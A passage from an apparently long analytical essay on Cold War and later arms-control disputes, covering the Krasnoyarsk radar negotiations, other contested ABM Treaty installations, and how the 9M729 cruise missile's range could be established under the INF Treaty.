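The next month six senior officials, including Shevardnadze, the defence minister and the head of the KGB, signed a memorandum on how to handle the American accusations. George Washington University has published it as *Considerations On issues relating to "violations" of the ABM Treaty*. The officials proposed that both countries mothball their disputed radars and drop their complaints. They also suggested a moratorium of more than a year on work at Krasnoyarsk, provided that the Americans did something similar in Britain. As a last resort, Moscow could offer to dismantle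 "the equipment of the Krasnoyarsk radar" if both countries gave up their right to leave the ABM Treaty for ten years. The officials advised leaving the other American accusations to the Standing Consultative Commission and keeping them out of the coming summit, which suggests that they saw the commission as a place to keep complaints from doing harm.

Moscow made its last-resort offer in July 1988. Karpov told reporters that the Soviet Union would dismantle the radar if the United States agreed to observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. He did not repeat the demand about Greenland and Britain, and he still said the radar was for tracking objects in space. That Friday the Soviet news agency Tass said a translator had left out some words. Karpov had offered to dismantle "the equipment of" the radar, according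 to the correction in the Los Angeles Times (1988). That phrase matches the internal memorandum of eight months earlier, so the narrower offer had probably been the policy all along.

The Americans considered the offer inadequate because of those three words. Moscow could install new equipment in the empty buildings, and some officials in Washington thought it could do so quickly. In a statement of 8 August, the White House demanded that Moscow dismantle the radar "without further delay and without condition" (Reagan Library, 1988).

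Moscow also wanted the ten-year promise to restrain the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's research programme on missile defences, some of them in space. In Washington's view, Moscow was asking it to limit a lawful programme in return for the removal of an illegal radar.

### The threat of a material breach

Karpov's offer came shortly after a White House meeting on whether to declare the radar a material breach. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says* reports that the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed a declaration. They argued that the United States had no forbidden project it wanted to start at once, while the Soviet Union could build a national missile defence fairly quickly if the treaty ended. The Pentagon, the CIA and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency replied that Moscow should not profit from illegal behaviour. Reagan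 chose to press the issue at the treaty's five-yearly review in August and to have the Pentagon study possible responses in the meantime.

The generals' objection points to a practical weakness in the Vienna Convention's remedy, since release from a treaty is worth little to a state that would rather keep it.

The review opened in Geneva on 24 August 1988. The American delegation had instructions to seek the demolition of both radar buildings, with their foundations blown up, to reject any trade for the radars in Greenland and Britain, and to avoid technical discussion. Over lunch on the first day, Karpov told the delegation's leader, William Burns, that Moscow recognised the radar was in the wrong location. According to the State Department's *Editorial Note*, he suggested that the Soviet Union could fit electronic or physical baffles to restrict the beam to space tracking and let American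 inspectors confirm the restriction. He hinted that it might even destroy the radar. By 30 August he was saying that he had no authority to agree to destroy it and that a faction in the Kremlin strongly opposed doing so. He then suggested that a joint Soviet-American crew run the radar to track objects in deep space.

The baffles and the joint crew could each have made the radar's declared purpose true. Washington turned them down because neither restored the lead time the treaty was supposed to guarantee. Moscow could remove a baffle or send the American crew home, and would then have a large radar in the interior without spending years building one.

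The conference ended without a joint statement. In its *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988), the United States warned that it would have to consider declaring a material breach, and said that the radar made it "impossible to conclude any future arms agreements" on strategic weapons or on defence and space. The next day, the *Soviet Statement in Connection with the Third Review of the Treaty* (1988) again described the radar as a space-tracking station outside the treaty's restrictions and dismissed the American claims as "assumptions, and subjective evaluations", although Karpov had privately conceded the point about location a week earlier.

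The Soviet delegation also proposed that the two countries tell each other in advance about plans for large phased-array radars and state the radars' purpose, and it asked for the Standing Consultative Commission to take up the unresolved questions that autumn. The American delegates had instructions to say that a second session of the commission that year was unnecessary, since the review had taken its place. By then the United States wanted a commitment to demolish the radar, and the commission could offer only further discussion.

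### How much had to come down

In September Gorbachev travelled to Krasnoyarsk and offered to turn the radar into an international centre for space research. Shevardnadze argued for the offer when he met Shultz in Washington later that month. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, he said that scientists from several countries would work there and remove any parts that violated the treaty. He asked why the radar should be destroyed if science could use it. Shultz answered that the radar's existence was the problem, since its owner could easily convert it back. He did not object to a space centre on the site if the radar was gone.

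By this point the dispute had largely shifted from what the radar was for to what could remain. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from the two sides' next session shows that the gap had narrowed. The Soviet side would destroy the face of the transmitter antenna but keep the building. Burns wanted both the transmitter and receiver buildings removed, but would let Moscow keep the offices and power plant and salvage the electronics.

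Nitze and Timbie, in *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, gave Shultz two criteria for judging any settlement. It had to eliminate the early-warning capability at the site and restore the time needed to build a forbidden radar there to what the negotiators had envisaged in 1972. Burns gave Karpov a simpler version of the second criterion in New York on 27 September, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988). He suggested as a rule of thumb that rebuilding the radar should take at least as long as building one from scratch. Even a sincere promise about future use could not meet this standard.

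Karpov resisted mostly because of money. He said the Soviet Union had spent "perhaps as much as a billion rubles" on the site and that there was considerable opposition at home to dismantling any of it. He readily acknowledged that the decision to build dated from the time of Leonid Brezhnev, who had died in 1982. The present leaders would give whatever assurances Washington needed, but they wanted to recover as much of the investment as they could.

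In October the Soviet government transferred the radar to its Academy of Sciences. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* quotes a West European ambassador who thought that the dispute had become a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Russians were determined not to make. This was probably partly true, but the antennas and buildings remained in place after the transfer, which Washington called an unsatisfactory response.

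### Admission and demolition

Moscow gave way a year later, in September 1989, when Shevardnadze brought President George H. W. Bush a letter from Gorbachev promising to take the radar down without conditions. Shevardnadze then met James Baker, the new secretary of state, at Jackson Hole in Wyoming. By Krepon's account, he told Baker that Krasnoyarsk was an early-warning radar and that the Soviet Union had built it there for convenience and to save money. But the joint statement of 23 September, which the two ministers sent to the United Nations, admitted no breach. *Lettre datée du 25 septembre 1989* (Baker and Shevardnadze, 1989) records that the Soviet side announced the complete dismantling of the radar as a way of strengthening the treaty. The Soviet side also asked again for reassurance about Greenland and Britain, which the Americans promised only to consider with their allies.

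On 23 October, Shevardnadze publicly admitted to the Soviet parliament that the station, "equal in size to the Egyptian Pyramids", was an open violation of the treaty. He said that the leadership had needed four years to "sort out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*. This is hard to reconcile with the memorandum he had signed in November 1987, which does not admit a violation but already discusses what to ask for in return for the radar's equipment.

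Demolition began in about May 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled* (1990). Some people in the Soviet Union still had not accepted it in January 1991, when the Moscow newspaper Rabochaya Tribuna published *Alternative Uses for Krasnoyarsk Site Suggested* (1991), a page of readers' letters discussing other uses for the site.

### Why Moscow gave way

New evidence does not explain the timing, because the United States had most of its technical case by the end of 1983 and Katayev had conceded the point internally by 1986. The evidence mattered more for its effect on third parties. Krepon names several prominent American supporters of arms control who rejected the Soviet explanation, including Robert McNamara, the former defence secretary, and Gerard Smith, who had led the American delegation in the ABM Treaty negotiations. If such supporters had believed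 the space-tracking claim, an American president would have found it much harder to hold up a nuclear treaty over the radar.

By tying new arms agreements to the radar, the United States gave the Soviet Union a reason to give it up. The treaty at stake was START, which was to cut both countries' strategic nuclear arsenals by about half, and Krepon thinks Gorbachev wanted and needed it. The July 1988 offer also came soon after the White House debate about a material breach. But the United States had signed the INF Treaty in December 1987 with the radar still standing, which may have encouraged Moscow to think that Washington would relent on START as well. The Soviet Union held out for a year even after the Americans had called new agreements impossible.

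New leaders could admit the mistake more easily because they had not made it. In the same October address, *Speech to the Plenary Session of the Supreme Soviet*, Shevardnadze (1989) condemned the invasion of Afghanistan and said that he and Gorbachev had learned of it from the radio and newspapers. But a change of leadership was clearly not enough by itself, since Gorbachev had been in power since March 1985 and his diplomats defended the radar for more than four years.

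Moscow's demands had changed by September 1989. At Jackson Hole the Soviet side stopped making START conditional on limits to American missile defences. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Remove Major Obstacle to Arms Treaty* treated this as the main news of the meeting. The joint statement also ended efforts to agree on a promise not to withdraw from the ABM Treaty. Moscow had been offering the radar in exchange for that promise, so it now had much less reason to keep the radar. Giving it up might protect the treaty better, because the violation had been one of the American arguments for the Strategic Defense Initiative. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* judged that Shevardnadze intended to remove that argument.

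American pressure may not explain the whole change. In *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, Podvig studied Katayev's papers and concluded that the Strategic Defense Initiative had complicated arms control more than it had advanced it. He found that Soviet positions emerged from bargaining among the military, the defense industry and the political leadership. Karpov's remarks about a hostile faction and a billion rubles suggest that similar bargaining took place over Krasnoyarsk. Most likely, linkage gave Gorbachev a strong reason to remove the radar, and he did so once he no longer wanted to trade it and could overcome the opposition at home.

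## Other installations whose purpose was disputed

Krasnoyarsk was the most serious of several disputes under the ABM Treaty. In the treaty's first fifteen years the United States made most of the accusations, according to Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), and most of its complaints concerned ambiguities in the text. The two governments narrowed some of these ambiguities by negotiating further agreed statements. One statement, which their commissioners initialled on 1 November 1978, made the owner's purpose irrelevant for almost every radar of a type that had taken part in missile-defence tests.

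### Radars of a tested type at Gomel

The treaty counted any radar of a type "tested in an ABM mode" as a missile-defence radar. According to the State Department, paragraph 8 of the 1978 statement provided that deploying such radars outside the permitted defence areas and test ranges "to carry out any functions" would be inconsistent with the promise not to provide a base for a national defence. A country could not, for example, justify putting a radar of a tested type at an airport by arguing that it would only direct airliners.

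The statement kept one exception based on purpose. Test ranges need radars that record what a missile does, so paragraph 6 exempted radars built and used only as instruments for testing weapons or military equipment. The negotiators attached a condition that satellites could check. Phased arrays above the three-million limit could qualify only at the agreed test ranges, as Ustinov (1978), the Soviet commissioner and not the defence minister of the same name, recorded in *Statement by Commissioner Ustinov*. The United States also used this exception when Soviet delegates complained about an American radar at the Kwajalein range in the Pacific. The Americans replied that it was an instrumentation radar, which they could move around the range as they liked.

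In 1987 the Soviet Union dismantled radars of two designs, which NATO called Flat Twin and Pawn Shop, at Sary Shagan, its missile-defence test range in Kazakhstan. It sent parts of them to an electronics plant near Gomel, about 500 km south-west of Moscow. The Flat Twin was modular, and the Pawn Shop fitted into a van-sized container. The Soviet Union said the plant was using the parts to set up a testing ground for tuning dish antennas for civilian use.

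Paragraph 8 made it unnecessary to refute this explanation, and the American instructions for the 1988 treaty review did not try to. They argued that both designs had gone through missile-defence tests at Sary Shagan many times, and that Gomel was neither a defence area nor a test range, so the radars were not allowed there "for any purpose".

President Reagan reported the violation to Congress on 2 December 1987, according to the Reagan Library (1987). According to the Los Angeles Times, American inspectors invited by Moscow finished photographing the equipment at Gomel and another radar near Moscow three weeks later. They found that the Gomel equipment was not operational, but this did not change the American finding because the rule applied to deployment, whether or not the radar was in use. Soviet workers had built a pedestal base for the Flat Twin, which Washington considered the start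 of deployment.

Because of the type rule, the Americans did not have to argue about purpose, but they still had to argue about what counts as deploying a radar. A factory that takes in pieces of a retired radar for reuse can fairly claim that it has not deployed anything, and Moscow always spoke of "individual components". The pedestal was the best American evidence, because a radar being broken up for parts does not need a mounting, although a testing ground for antennas would also need mountings.

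A rule based on equipment type also requires the accuser to track every unit. The State Department complained that Moscow had not properly explained what had happened to a third Pawn Shop, or how the United States could be sure that it would no longer be used for missile defence.

The Soviet Union gave up the old radar parts at Gomel much more readily than the Krasnoyarsk radar, since it lost little by destroying them and could end a complaint. According to the State Department, Karpov told the Americans in August 1988 that Moscow would dismantle Gomel if the two sides settled the Krasnoyarsk dispute. Washington wanted the parts cut up or crushed. In October Moscow offered to destroy them, while still denying any violation, and it destroyed them that winter, well before it conceded on Krasnoyarsk.

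### Thule and Fylingdales

Nobody disputed the purpose of the American early-warning radars at Thule, in Greenland, and Fylingdales, in northern England. In 1972 both sites already had radars with older kinds of antenna. In the 1980s the United States replaced the one at Thule with a large phased array and began to do the same at Fylingdales.

The Soviet objection relied on the Americans' own description of the radars. The Thule array's potential was well above three million, and Washington said that it was for early warning. Article VI(b) required a new early-warning radar to be on the periphery of its owner's national territory, and Greenland belongs to Denmark. Some Americans agreed with the objection. The Christian Science Monitor's *Updating radars violates treaty. Analyst says US is 'nibbling' at ABM treaty* (1986) quoted an analyst named Schwartz, who said that Greenland could not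 by any stretch of the imagination be the edge of American territory. He said the radars also broke the treaty's ban on placing missile-defence components abroad. The State Department replied that early-warning radars were not missile-defence components and could not substitute for them.

The United States' main defence was that both stations were older than the treaty. Article VI(b) applies only to radars deployed "in the future", so it did not cover existing ones, and nothing in the treaty limited their modernisation. The United States also held that new equipment at an old station was not a deployment under Agreed Statement F. The State Department wrote that the treaty "grandfathers" the two sites, not merely the equipment that stood there in 1972. The British government took the same position in the House of Lords, where Lord Trefgarne stated that the treaty did not prohibit the modernisation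 of existing early-warning radars (Hansard, 1986).

The treaty's wording supports this argument less than Washington suggested. Article VI(b) restricts radars and does not mention sites, and the array at Thule was a new radar in any ordinary sense. The treaty expressly permits the modernisation and replacement of missile-defence systems but has no such clause for early-warning radars. The United States answered that modernising or replacing those radars needed no permission because nothing restricted it. That answer is reasonable for repairs or new electronics but weaker for phased arrays, because Statement F specifically restricted that technology and neither site had a phased array in 1972.

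The treaty's purpose supports the American position. As the State Department argued, the negotiators were concerned about large phased arrays in each country's interior, and Greenland and northern England are thousands of kilometres from the American cities and missile silos that a defence would protect. Even The Christian Science Monitor's article conceded that a radar in Greenland might not help to defend America. So the Soviet Union probably had the better case on the wording, and the United States on whether the radars posed the danger the treaty was meant to prevent. Members of the American team that had negotiated the treaty later disagreed about the radars.

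Each government also changed its reading of "deploy" to suit its own radars. The United States held that a base for a dismantled radar at Gomel was the start of deployment, but that a complete new radar at Thule was not deployment. The Soviet Union maintained that the unfinished Krasnoyarsk radar did not yet exist, but called Fylingdales a violation when construction there had only begun.

The requirement that a radar face outward also caused trouble. The United States had built early-warning radars called PAVE PAWS on its coasts, each with a field of view of 240 degrees. On a straight coast the sea takes up only 180 degrees, so about 60 degrees of the view would be over land. The American delegates had instructions to reply, if the Soviet side questioned this, that the treaty did not mention coverage and that a wide view reduced the number of radars needed. Since 1975 Moscow had also raised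 a broader worry, that these stations were powerful enough for missile defence and, together with the radar at Grand Forks, could form the base of a national system.

Thule became a major issue in Danish security politics in early 1987, as Fischer (1993) describes in *The Modernization of the US Radar Installation at Thule, Greenland*. The Soviet Union asked in 1988 to visit the radar, and in February 1990 the United States agreed to let Soviet experts see both stations. A visit might reassure the experts about the radars' capabilities, but it could not settle whether replacing an old radar counted as deploying a new one.

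### Vardø and the reversal of roles

In 2000 Moscow accused the United States of passing off a military radar, Globus II, as a space-tracking radar. It stood at Vardø in northern Norway, 60 km from the Russian border. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says U.S. Radar Violates ABM Treaty* reports that American and Norwegian officials said it only tracked debris in orbit so that satellites could avoid it. The Russian defence ministry said it was used to spy on Russian missile launches, and Leonid Ivashov, a department head at the ministry, said its main purpose was to take part in missile defence. An unnamed Russian general called this "especially outrageous" after the American campaign against the Krasnoyarsk radar.

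The general argued, much as the Americans had in the 1980s, that the radar was badly placed for its declared purpose. He said that anyone who wanted to watch space junk would have built near the equator, not beside the Plesetsk launch site and the Northern Fleet. Theodore Postol, a specialist in missile-defence radars at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, agreed. Geometry partly supports them. Every orbit crosses the equator, but an object in an orbit tilted by 50 degrees never passes north of the 50th parallel, and Vardø lies at about 70 degrees north. A radar there would miss much of the debris in low orbits, though it would often detect objects that pass near the poles.

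The radar's history was also suspicious. By the Russian account, the Americans had built it because an earlier radar at Vardø was too weak to follow all of Russia's missile tests. They had tested it in California in 1995 and then given it to Norway's military intelligence service, an odd operator for a debris monitor. The Norwegian defence minister called the Vardø radars debris monitors but declined to comment on their intelligence tasks, which were secret.

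This evidence makes it likely that the radar tracked Russian missiles, but tracking missile tests was not necessarily a violation. Statement F also set no location for radars used for verification, which includes following the other side's missile tests. To show a breach, Russia had to connect the radar with missile defence, and its evidence for that connection was weaker. The general called Vardø "the last link" in a chain of radars for a future American defence. A Pentagon official said that the radar was not part of any missile defence and that there were no plans to make it part of one.

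Postol made a more specific technical argument, that Globus II could follow warheads and decoys for 10 or 15 minutes of flight and record their detailed radar signatures, which would help the United States design a better defence. Collecting data to design a defence is different from guiding its interceptors, and Postol said only that the radar violated the "spirit" of the treaty. He proposed that the United States and Norway either tear it down or promise to switch it off during Russian missile tests. Russia could have checked such a promise by listening for the radar's signal, without establishing what the radar was for. But Ivashov said his department did not plan to ask Norway for an inspection, and the treaty ended two years later.

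### The laser at Sary Shagan

The United States also made public claims about a laser at Sary Shagan. The 1985 edition of *Soviet Military Power*, the Pentagon's survey of Soviet forces, said that Soviet ground-based lasers could already interfere with American satellites, and attributed some of this capability to the Sary Shagan range. The Pentagon did not allege a treaty violation. The ABM Treaty did not ban anti-satellite weapons as such, and it allowed testing of ground-based missile defences that used new physical principles, as Physics Today (1989) noted.

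On 8 July 1989 a group of Americans visited the laser, on a trip that the Natural Resources Defense Council and the Soviet Academy of Sciences had arranged. Cochran, Paine and von Hippel (1989), in *Sary Shagan and Kyshtym*, recorded what their hosts told them and what they saw. The declared purpose was research on laser radar, which finds the distance of an object by bouncing light off it. One system combined 19 ruby lasers of 5 watts each. The other was a carbon dioxide laser with an output of 20 kilowatts, of which only 1 to 2 kilowatts reached the mirrors that aimed the beam. The whole complex had a power supply of 5 megawatts, so the share that left as a carbon dioxide beam was at most

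2 kW ÷ 5,000 kW = 0.0004

or 0.04 percent. An analyst who could estimate the power supply from outside but had to guess the efficiency of the lasers could easily overestimate the beam many times over.

The power figures came from Soviet scientists, who might have understated them, but the visitors could see the optics themselves. The mirrors were uncooled and exposed to the building's air, so a powerful beam would quickly overheat them. The facility also lacked adaptive optics, the adjustable mirrors that correct for atmospheric distortion. The hosts said the facility regularly tracked aircraft carrying special reflectors at up to 60 or 70 km, but had never managed to track a satellite continuously. The delegation concluded that the laser would have to be 1,000 times more powerful to damage a satellite, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet 'Star Wars' Laser Facility Still Poses Threat,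 Pentagon Says* (1989).

The Pentagon reviewed the visitors' videotape and kept its estimate. Its spokesman said that the tape "just confirms what we have been saying". At the time, the Pentagon was asking Congress for $94.5 million for similar American weapons and citing the Soviet capability as a reason. The organisers of the visit favoured arms control, so they also had an interest in finding the laser harmless. But the Pentagon's published reply did not explain how uncooled mirrors could handle a weapon's beam, and the visitors were almost certainly right about this laser.

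Their hosts gave them a less complete account of the site's purpose. An undated Soviet memorandum, *Reference Note On the proposal of comrade Y. P. Velikhov*, apparently from early 1987, had advised against inviting foreigners to the site. It described the ruby lasers as a genuine device for measuring the positions of objects in space, and the other installation as an experimental mock-up of a guidance system for laser weapons. The note put the power of that installation's laser at about 5 kilowatts, less than the visitors' figure, and said a specialist would see at once that the installation was not a measuring device. The site was thus part of weapons research but had no weapon that could damage a satellite. The visitors also saw an empty underground hall, perhaps 70 m long, which Soviet engineers had built around 1970 for a high-powered laser and then abandoned.

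The note predicted that showing such old equipment would make the Soviet Union look either backward or insincere, and that Americans would ask what else was on the range. Frank Gaffney, a former Pentagon official, responded to the visit this way, saying that the delegation had taken a "snapshot" of one part of a much larger military capability. The note confirms that the range had more than the visitors saw, including a prototype laser weapon for use against aircraft. That supported Gaffney's suspicion of the range as a whole, but not the Pentagon's estimate of the laser that the visitors had examined.

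## Whether the 9M729 missile could fly beyond 500 kilometres

The INF Treaty's capability rule was based on how far a missile could fly, whereas the Krasnoyarsk dispute was about what a radar was for. Russia's plans for the 9M729 cruise missile still mattered, however, because of a clause about testing, and the missile's range was hard to establish from outside.

### How the treaty measured range

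In the Reagan Library's text, the ban covered possessing, producing and flight-testing missiles, and it depended on a missile's "range capability". A missile that could fly exactly 500 km was illegal. The ban also covered launchers, and it applied whether the warhead was nuclear or conventional.

A ballistic missile burns its fuel early in the flight and then coasts, whereas a cruise missile is in effect a small pilotless aircraft whose engine runs most of the way. The negotiators defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance to which its owner had tested it, but a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could cover "in its standard design mode flying until fuel exhaustion", measured along its path over the ground.

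Under the ballistic rule, a country could keep a missile legal by never testing it at long range. The missile analyst Fabian Hoffmann, writing in The Insider's *With neighbors like these* (2025), thinks Russia benefited from this with its 9M723 ballistic missile, which it originally tested below 500 km but which can almost certainly fly further. Limiting tests would not have made a cruise missile legal. If it could fly 600 km on a full tank, the treaty banned it even if it had never flown more than 300 km.

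This stricter rule is also harder to apply. The Congressional Research Service points out that cruise missiles can turn in flight and come down short of their maximum range, which varies with altitude and route. One observed flight gives analysts a baseline, but they also need to estimate the missile's weight and fuel capacity. Article VII, which contains the range rules, does not define "standard design mode", so a missile's owner could dispute the altitude and speed at which to measure its range.

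The negotiators avoided the problem for missiles that already existed in 1987 by listing them. The treaty banned the Soviet Oka ballistic missile, which NATO called the SS-23, by name, even though the Soviet Union declared its maximum range to be 400 km. According to *Five Years without the INF Treaty* (2024), upgrades could have increased that range. The negotiators could not list the 9M729 because Russia began to develop it about two decades later.

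The treaty's type rules also covered launchers, so if one had ever contained or fired a forbidden missile, every launcher of that type was illegal. This gave Russia a strong reason to keep the 9M729's launch vehicle separate from its others. *9M729 (SSC-8)*, an entry in the missile database of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, says the vehicle reportedly "closely resembles" the lawful launcher of Russia's Iskander-M ballistic missiles. If Russia had fired a forbidden 9M729 from an ordinary Iskander-M launcher, all launchers of that type would have become illegal.

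### Where the missile was to be based

The treaty banned only land-based missiles. Navies and air forces could keep cruise missiles with the same range, partly because lorries are easier to hide than ships and bombers. But a missile launched from a ship may be almost identical to one launched from a lorry. According to CSIS, the 9M729 is probably a ground-launched version of the Russian navy's Kalibr.

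A country that develops a naval missile will often want to fire it on land first, and Article VII allowed this. A cruise missile that was not to be used in a ground-based mode did not count as ground-launched if its owner tested it from a fixed land-based launcher at a test site. The owner had to use that launcher only for tests, and it had to be distinguishable from the launchers of ground-based missiles.

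The INF Treaty's rule on missile capability contained a small exception based on purpose. If two identical missiles each flew 2,000 km from the same pad, one launch could be legal because the missile was meant for a submarine, and the other illegal because it was meant for a lorry. Satellites can show that a launcher is bolted to a concrete pad at a test range and doesn't look like an army vehicle, but they can't show whether the missile will later go to the navy or the army, because that depends on the owner's plans.

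The missile exception was narrower than the ABM Treaty's exception for space-tracking radars, which set no condition on location. But its visible conditions all concerned the launch and did not help the other side find out where the owner would later deploy the missile. The other side might learn that only when the missile appeared on a ship or a lorry, by which time the owner would have finished most of the testing.

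### A test programme in two parts

For several years, American officials accused Russia of breaking the treaty without saying publicly how. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, a briefing to reporters in November 2018, explained more fully. It said that Russia had probably begun developing the 9M729 in secret by the mid-2000s, while Novator, the missile's design bureau, was working on other cruise missiles that closely resembled it. Testing started in the late 2000s, and by 2015 Russia had completed a full programme of flight tests from both fixed and mobile launchers.

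According to Coats, Russia first fired the missile from a fixed launcher to distances "well over 500 kilometers". It then fired it from a mobile launcher at the same site to distances below 500 km. Each set of flights had a possible lawful explanation, but the other set contradicted it.

| Flights | Lawful explanation | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Well over 500 km, from a fixed launcher | The missile is for ships or aircraft | Russia also fired it from a mobile ground launcher |
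| Under 500 km, from a mobile launcher | The missile cannot fly 500 km | It had already flown much further |

The engineers would have lost little by splitting the tests this way. They could use the long flights to check that the engine, fuel system and guidance worked over the full distance, and the short ones to check that the missile could leave its canister on a vehicle, start its engine and settle into level flight, which all happens early on. A long flight from the vehicle would have taught them little more and would have plainly violated the treaty.

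Russia's intentions affect when the violation began but not whether the finished missile was legal. If Russia meant the missile for the army from the start, as Coats alleged, the exception never applied and even the earliest long flight broke the treaty. If Novator instead designed a naval missile and someone later decided to put it on a lorry, the early flights were lawful, but the missile became a forbidden ground-launched one when it was first launched from the lorry, because it kept its range. The Americans therefore didn't need to prove what Russia was planning in 2008.

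The Americans needed to prove that the missile Russia tested from a fixed launcher was the same one it tested from a mobile launcher. If Russia had fired a naval Kalibr from the fixed launcher and a shorter-range army missile from the mobile one, it would have broken no rule. Coats said that Russia probably expected its parallel work on permitted cruise missiles at the site to provide cover. Similar missiles from one design bureau are hard to tell apart from a distance, and Article VII does not say how much two cruise missiles must differ to count as separate types. The Americans may have had good evidence that the missiles were the same, such as intercepted test signals, but they did not publish it.

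Some earlier American statements made the case sound simpler. The Congressional Research Service quotes Obama administration officials describing a missile "flight-tested as a ground-launched cruise-missile system to these ranges". A reader might have pictured a long flight from an army launcher, which is not what Coats described, and could easily have missed that the case depended on combining two sets of tests. The earlier statements are consistent with his if the officials regarded the missile as ground-based from the start and so counted the long flights from the fixed launcher.

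The published dates also conflict. CSIS gives July 2014 for the first test firing, but it also says that flight testing began in 2008. The State Department published its finding that Russia had already flight-tested a banned missile in July 2014, so 2008 must be closer to the truth. CSIS also lists a reported test in September 2015. American officials said the missile stayed within 500 km in that test, which would fit the mobile series.

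### The Russian explanation

Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States had published its designation, 9M729, in late 2017, and then said that the missile could not fly far enough to break the treaty. On 26 November 2018 Sergey Ryabkov, a deputy foreign minister, called the American claims "fabrications" and described the 9M729 as an improved missile for the Iskander-M system. He said that Russia had launched it to its maximum range at the Kapustin Yar test site on 18 September 2017, and that it had flown less than 480 km.

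That flight took place at least two years after the test programme Coats described had ended, so it could not rebut the American claim about the earlier flights. It was also weak evidence of the missile's range, because only the Russians knew how much fuel it carried. Coats said Russia had refused to answer questions about the long flights from the fixed launcher, despite receiving detailed information about them.

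On 23 January 2019 the Russian defence and foreign ministries displayed the missile's canister and launcher to foreign military attachés and journalists near Moscow. Russia gave the maximum range as 480 km, 10 km less than it claimed for the 9M728, an older cruise missile that the United States had not accused of breaking the treaty. The 9M729 was 53 cm longer. Lieutenant General Mikhail Matveevsky, the head of Russia's missile and artillery forces, said the extra length held a more powerful warhead and better guidance equipment. A diagram showed both missiles with practically the same engine and fuel tank.

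This explanation is physically possible. A heavier missile with the same engine and fuel would fly slightly less far, even if it were longer. But this explains only the difference between the two missiles' ranges. The 480 km figure for the 9M729 also depends on the 490 km figure for the 9M728, which the explanation does not support.

Matveevsky also said that all tests of ground-to-ground missiles at the site between 2008 and 2014 had stayed below the treaty limit. This comes close to denying the American account, but his table of tests did not include naval missiles. If Russian officials had classed the long flights from the fixed launcher as naval tests, they could have left them out and still considered the statement accurate. The Americans could have narrowed the disagreement by publishing the date and distance of one long flight, and the Russians by listing every cruise missile they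 had fired from that launcher.

### What it would take to measure the range

No American or NATO officials attended the display. The Americans called it a public relations event and said that a stationary canister could not show how far the missile could fly. They were right about the canister, though they also had political reasons to stay away. The canister hid the missile, and the diagram was Russia's own. Visitors could at most have measured the outside of the canister, which would have given an upper limit on the missile's fuel but not the actual amount.

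The range of a cruise missile in steady flight depends mainly on three quantities:

range = speed × fuel ÷ fuel burned per hour

Inspectors would therefore have had to measure the usable volume of the fuel tank and the density of the fuel. They would also have needed to know how much thrust the missile required at its normal speed and height, and to run the engine on a test stand to measure how fast it burned fuel at that thrust. Flight records would have been better still if they included the fuel flow and the amount left at the end, because they would have shown how the engine and airframe performed together.

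Even careful measurements would apply only to the missile that the inspectors examined. Russia could have prepared one with a small tank for the inspection, so the inspectors would have needed to choose a missile from an operational unit themselves. Andrea Thompson, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said that inspecting the missile would not let the United States "confirm the distance that missile can travel". She was certainly right about a visual inspection. Draining the tank of a missile that American inspectors had picked at random and running its engine might have confirmed the range, but a country would be reluctant to let an adversary learn that much about a weapon in service.

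A demonstration flight can also understate a missile's range, because the owner can leave the tank partly empty, make the missile circle or program it to come down early. Even many flights of 480 km would not prove that the 9M729 couldn't exceed 500 km, so it was difficult for Russia to prove its innocence, even if it had been innocent. One reliable record of a flight beyond 500 km, however, would be enough to prove the American charge.

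### Estimates from published dimensions

Analysts who can't see the secret flight data can estimate the missile's range from its size. In The Insider, Hoffmann did this using Russia's own figures where he could. He started with the Kalibr 3M14E, an export missile that looks much like the 9M728 and is 6.2 m long without its booster. Russia had admitted that the 9M729 was 53 cm longer than the 9M728, so he estimated its length at 6.73 m. A 2019 graphic from the Russian state outlet Sputnik showed the same length and a diameter of 51.3 cm, although Hoffmann did not know whether officials had supplied it.

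He then estimated how much of the missile could hold fuel. He allowed for the folded wings, which take up part of the tank section, assumed that a quarter of the air-inlet section could hold fuel, and set aside ten percent of the volume for structure, pipes and fuel that the engine can't reach. This left about 433 litres, which would hold about 407 kg of a dense missile fuel similar to the American JP-10, at 0.94 kg per litre.

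For the engine he used published figures for the TRDD-50, which powers the Kalibr family. At full thrust it would burn about 314 kg an hour. Hoffmann assumed that the missile cruises at 800 km/h on roughly 60 percent of full thrust, which reduces the consumption to about 188 kg an hour:

407 kg ÷ 188 kg/h ≈ 2.16 hours

2.16 h × 800 km/h ≈ 1,728 km

Hoffmann did not regard this as an exact range, but he argued that reasonable assumptions put it far above 500 km. At the same speed and consumption, a flight of 480 km would take 0.6 hours and use about 113 kg of fuel, or 120 litres. A plain cylinder with the missile's dimensions has a volume of about 1,390 litres, so the fuel would occupy less than 9 percent of the missile. Hoffmann called a tank of this sort "comically small".

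The conclusion also holds under fairly harsh changes to his assumptions. If the engine ran at full thrust all the way without the missile flying any faster, the range would fall to about 1,040 km. If the missile also carried ordinary kerosene, at about 0.8 kg per litre, it would fly about 880 km. The estimate drops below the 500 km limit, to about 440 km, only if the tank is halved as well.

The size of the fuel tank is still the weakest part of the calculation, because Russia's defence was that the tank was small and Hoffmann could not see inside. He estimated how much fuel a sensible designer could have fitted into a missile of that size. A designer who had to obey a treaty might have fitted less, perhaps using the space for a heavier warhead. This seems unlikely for a missile with an efficient turbofan engine from a long-range family, but the outside dimensions alone can't rule it out.

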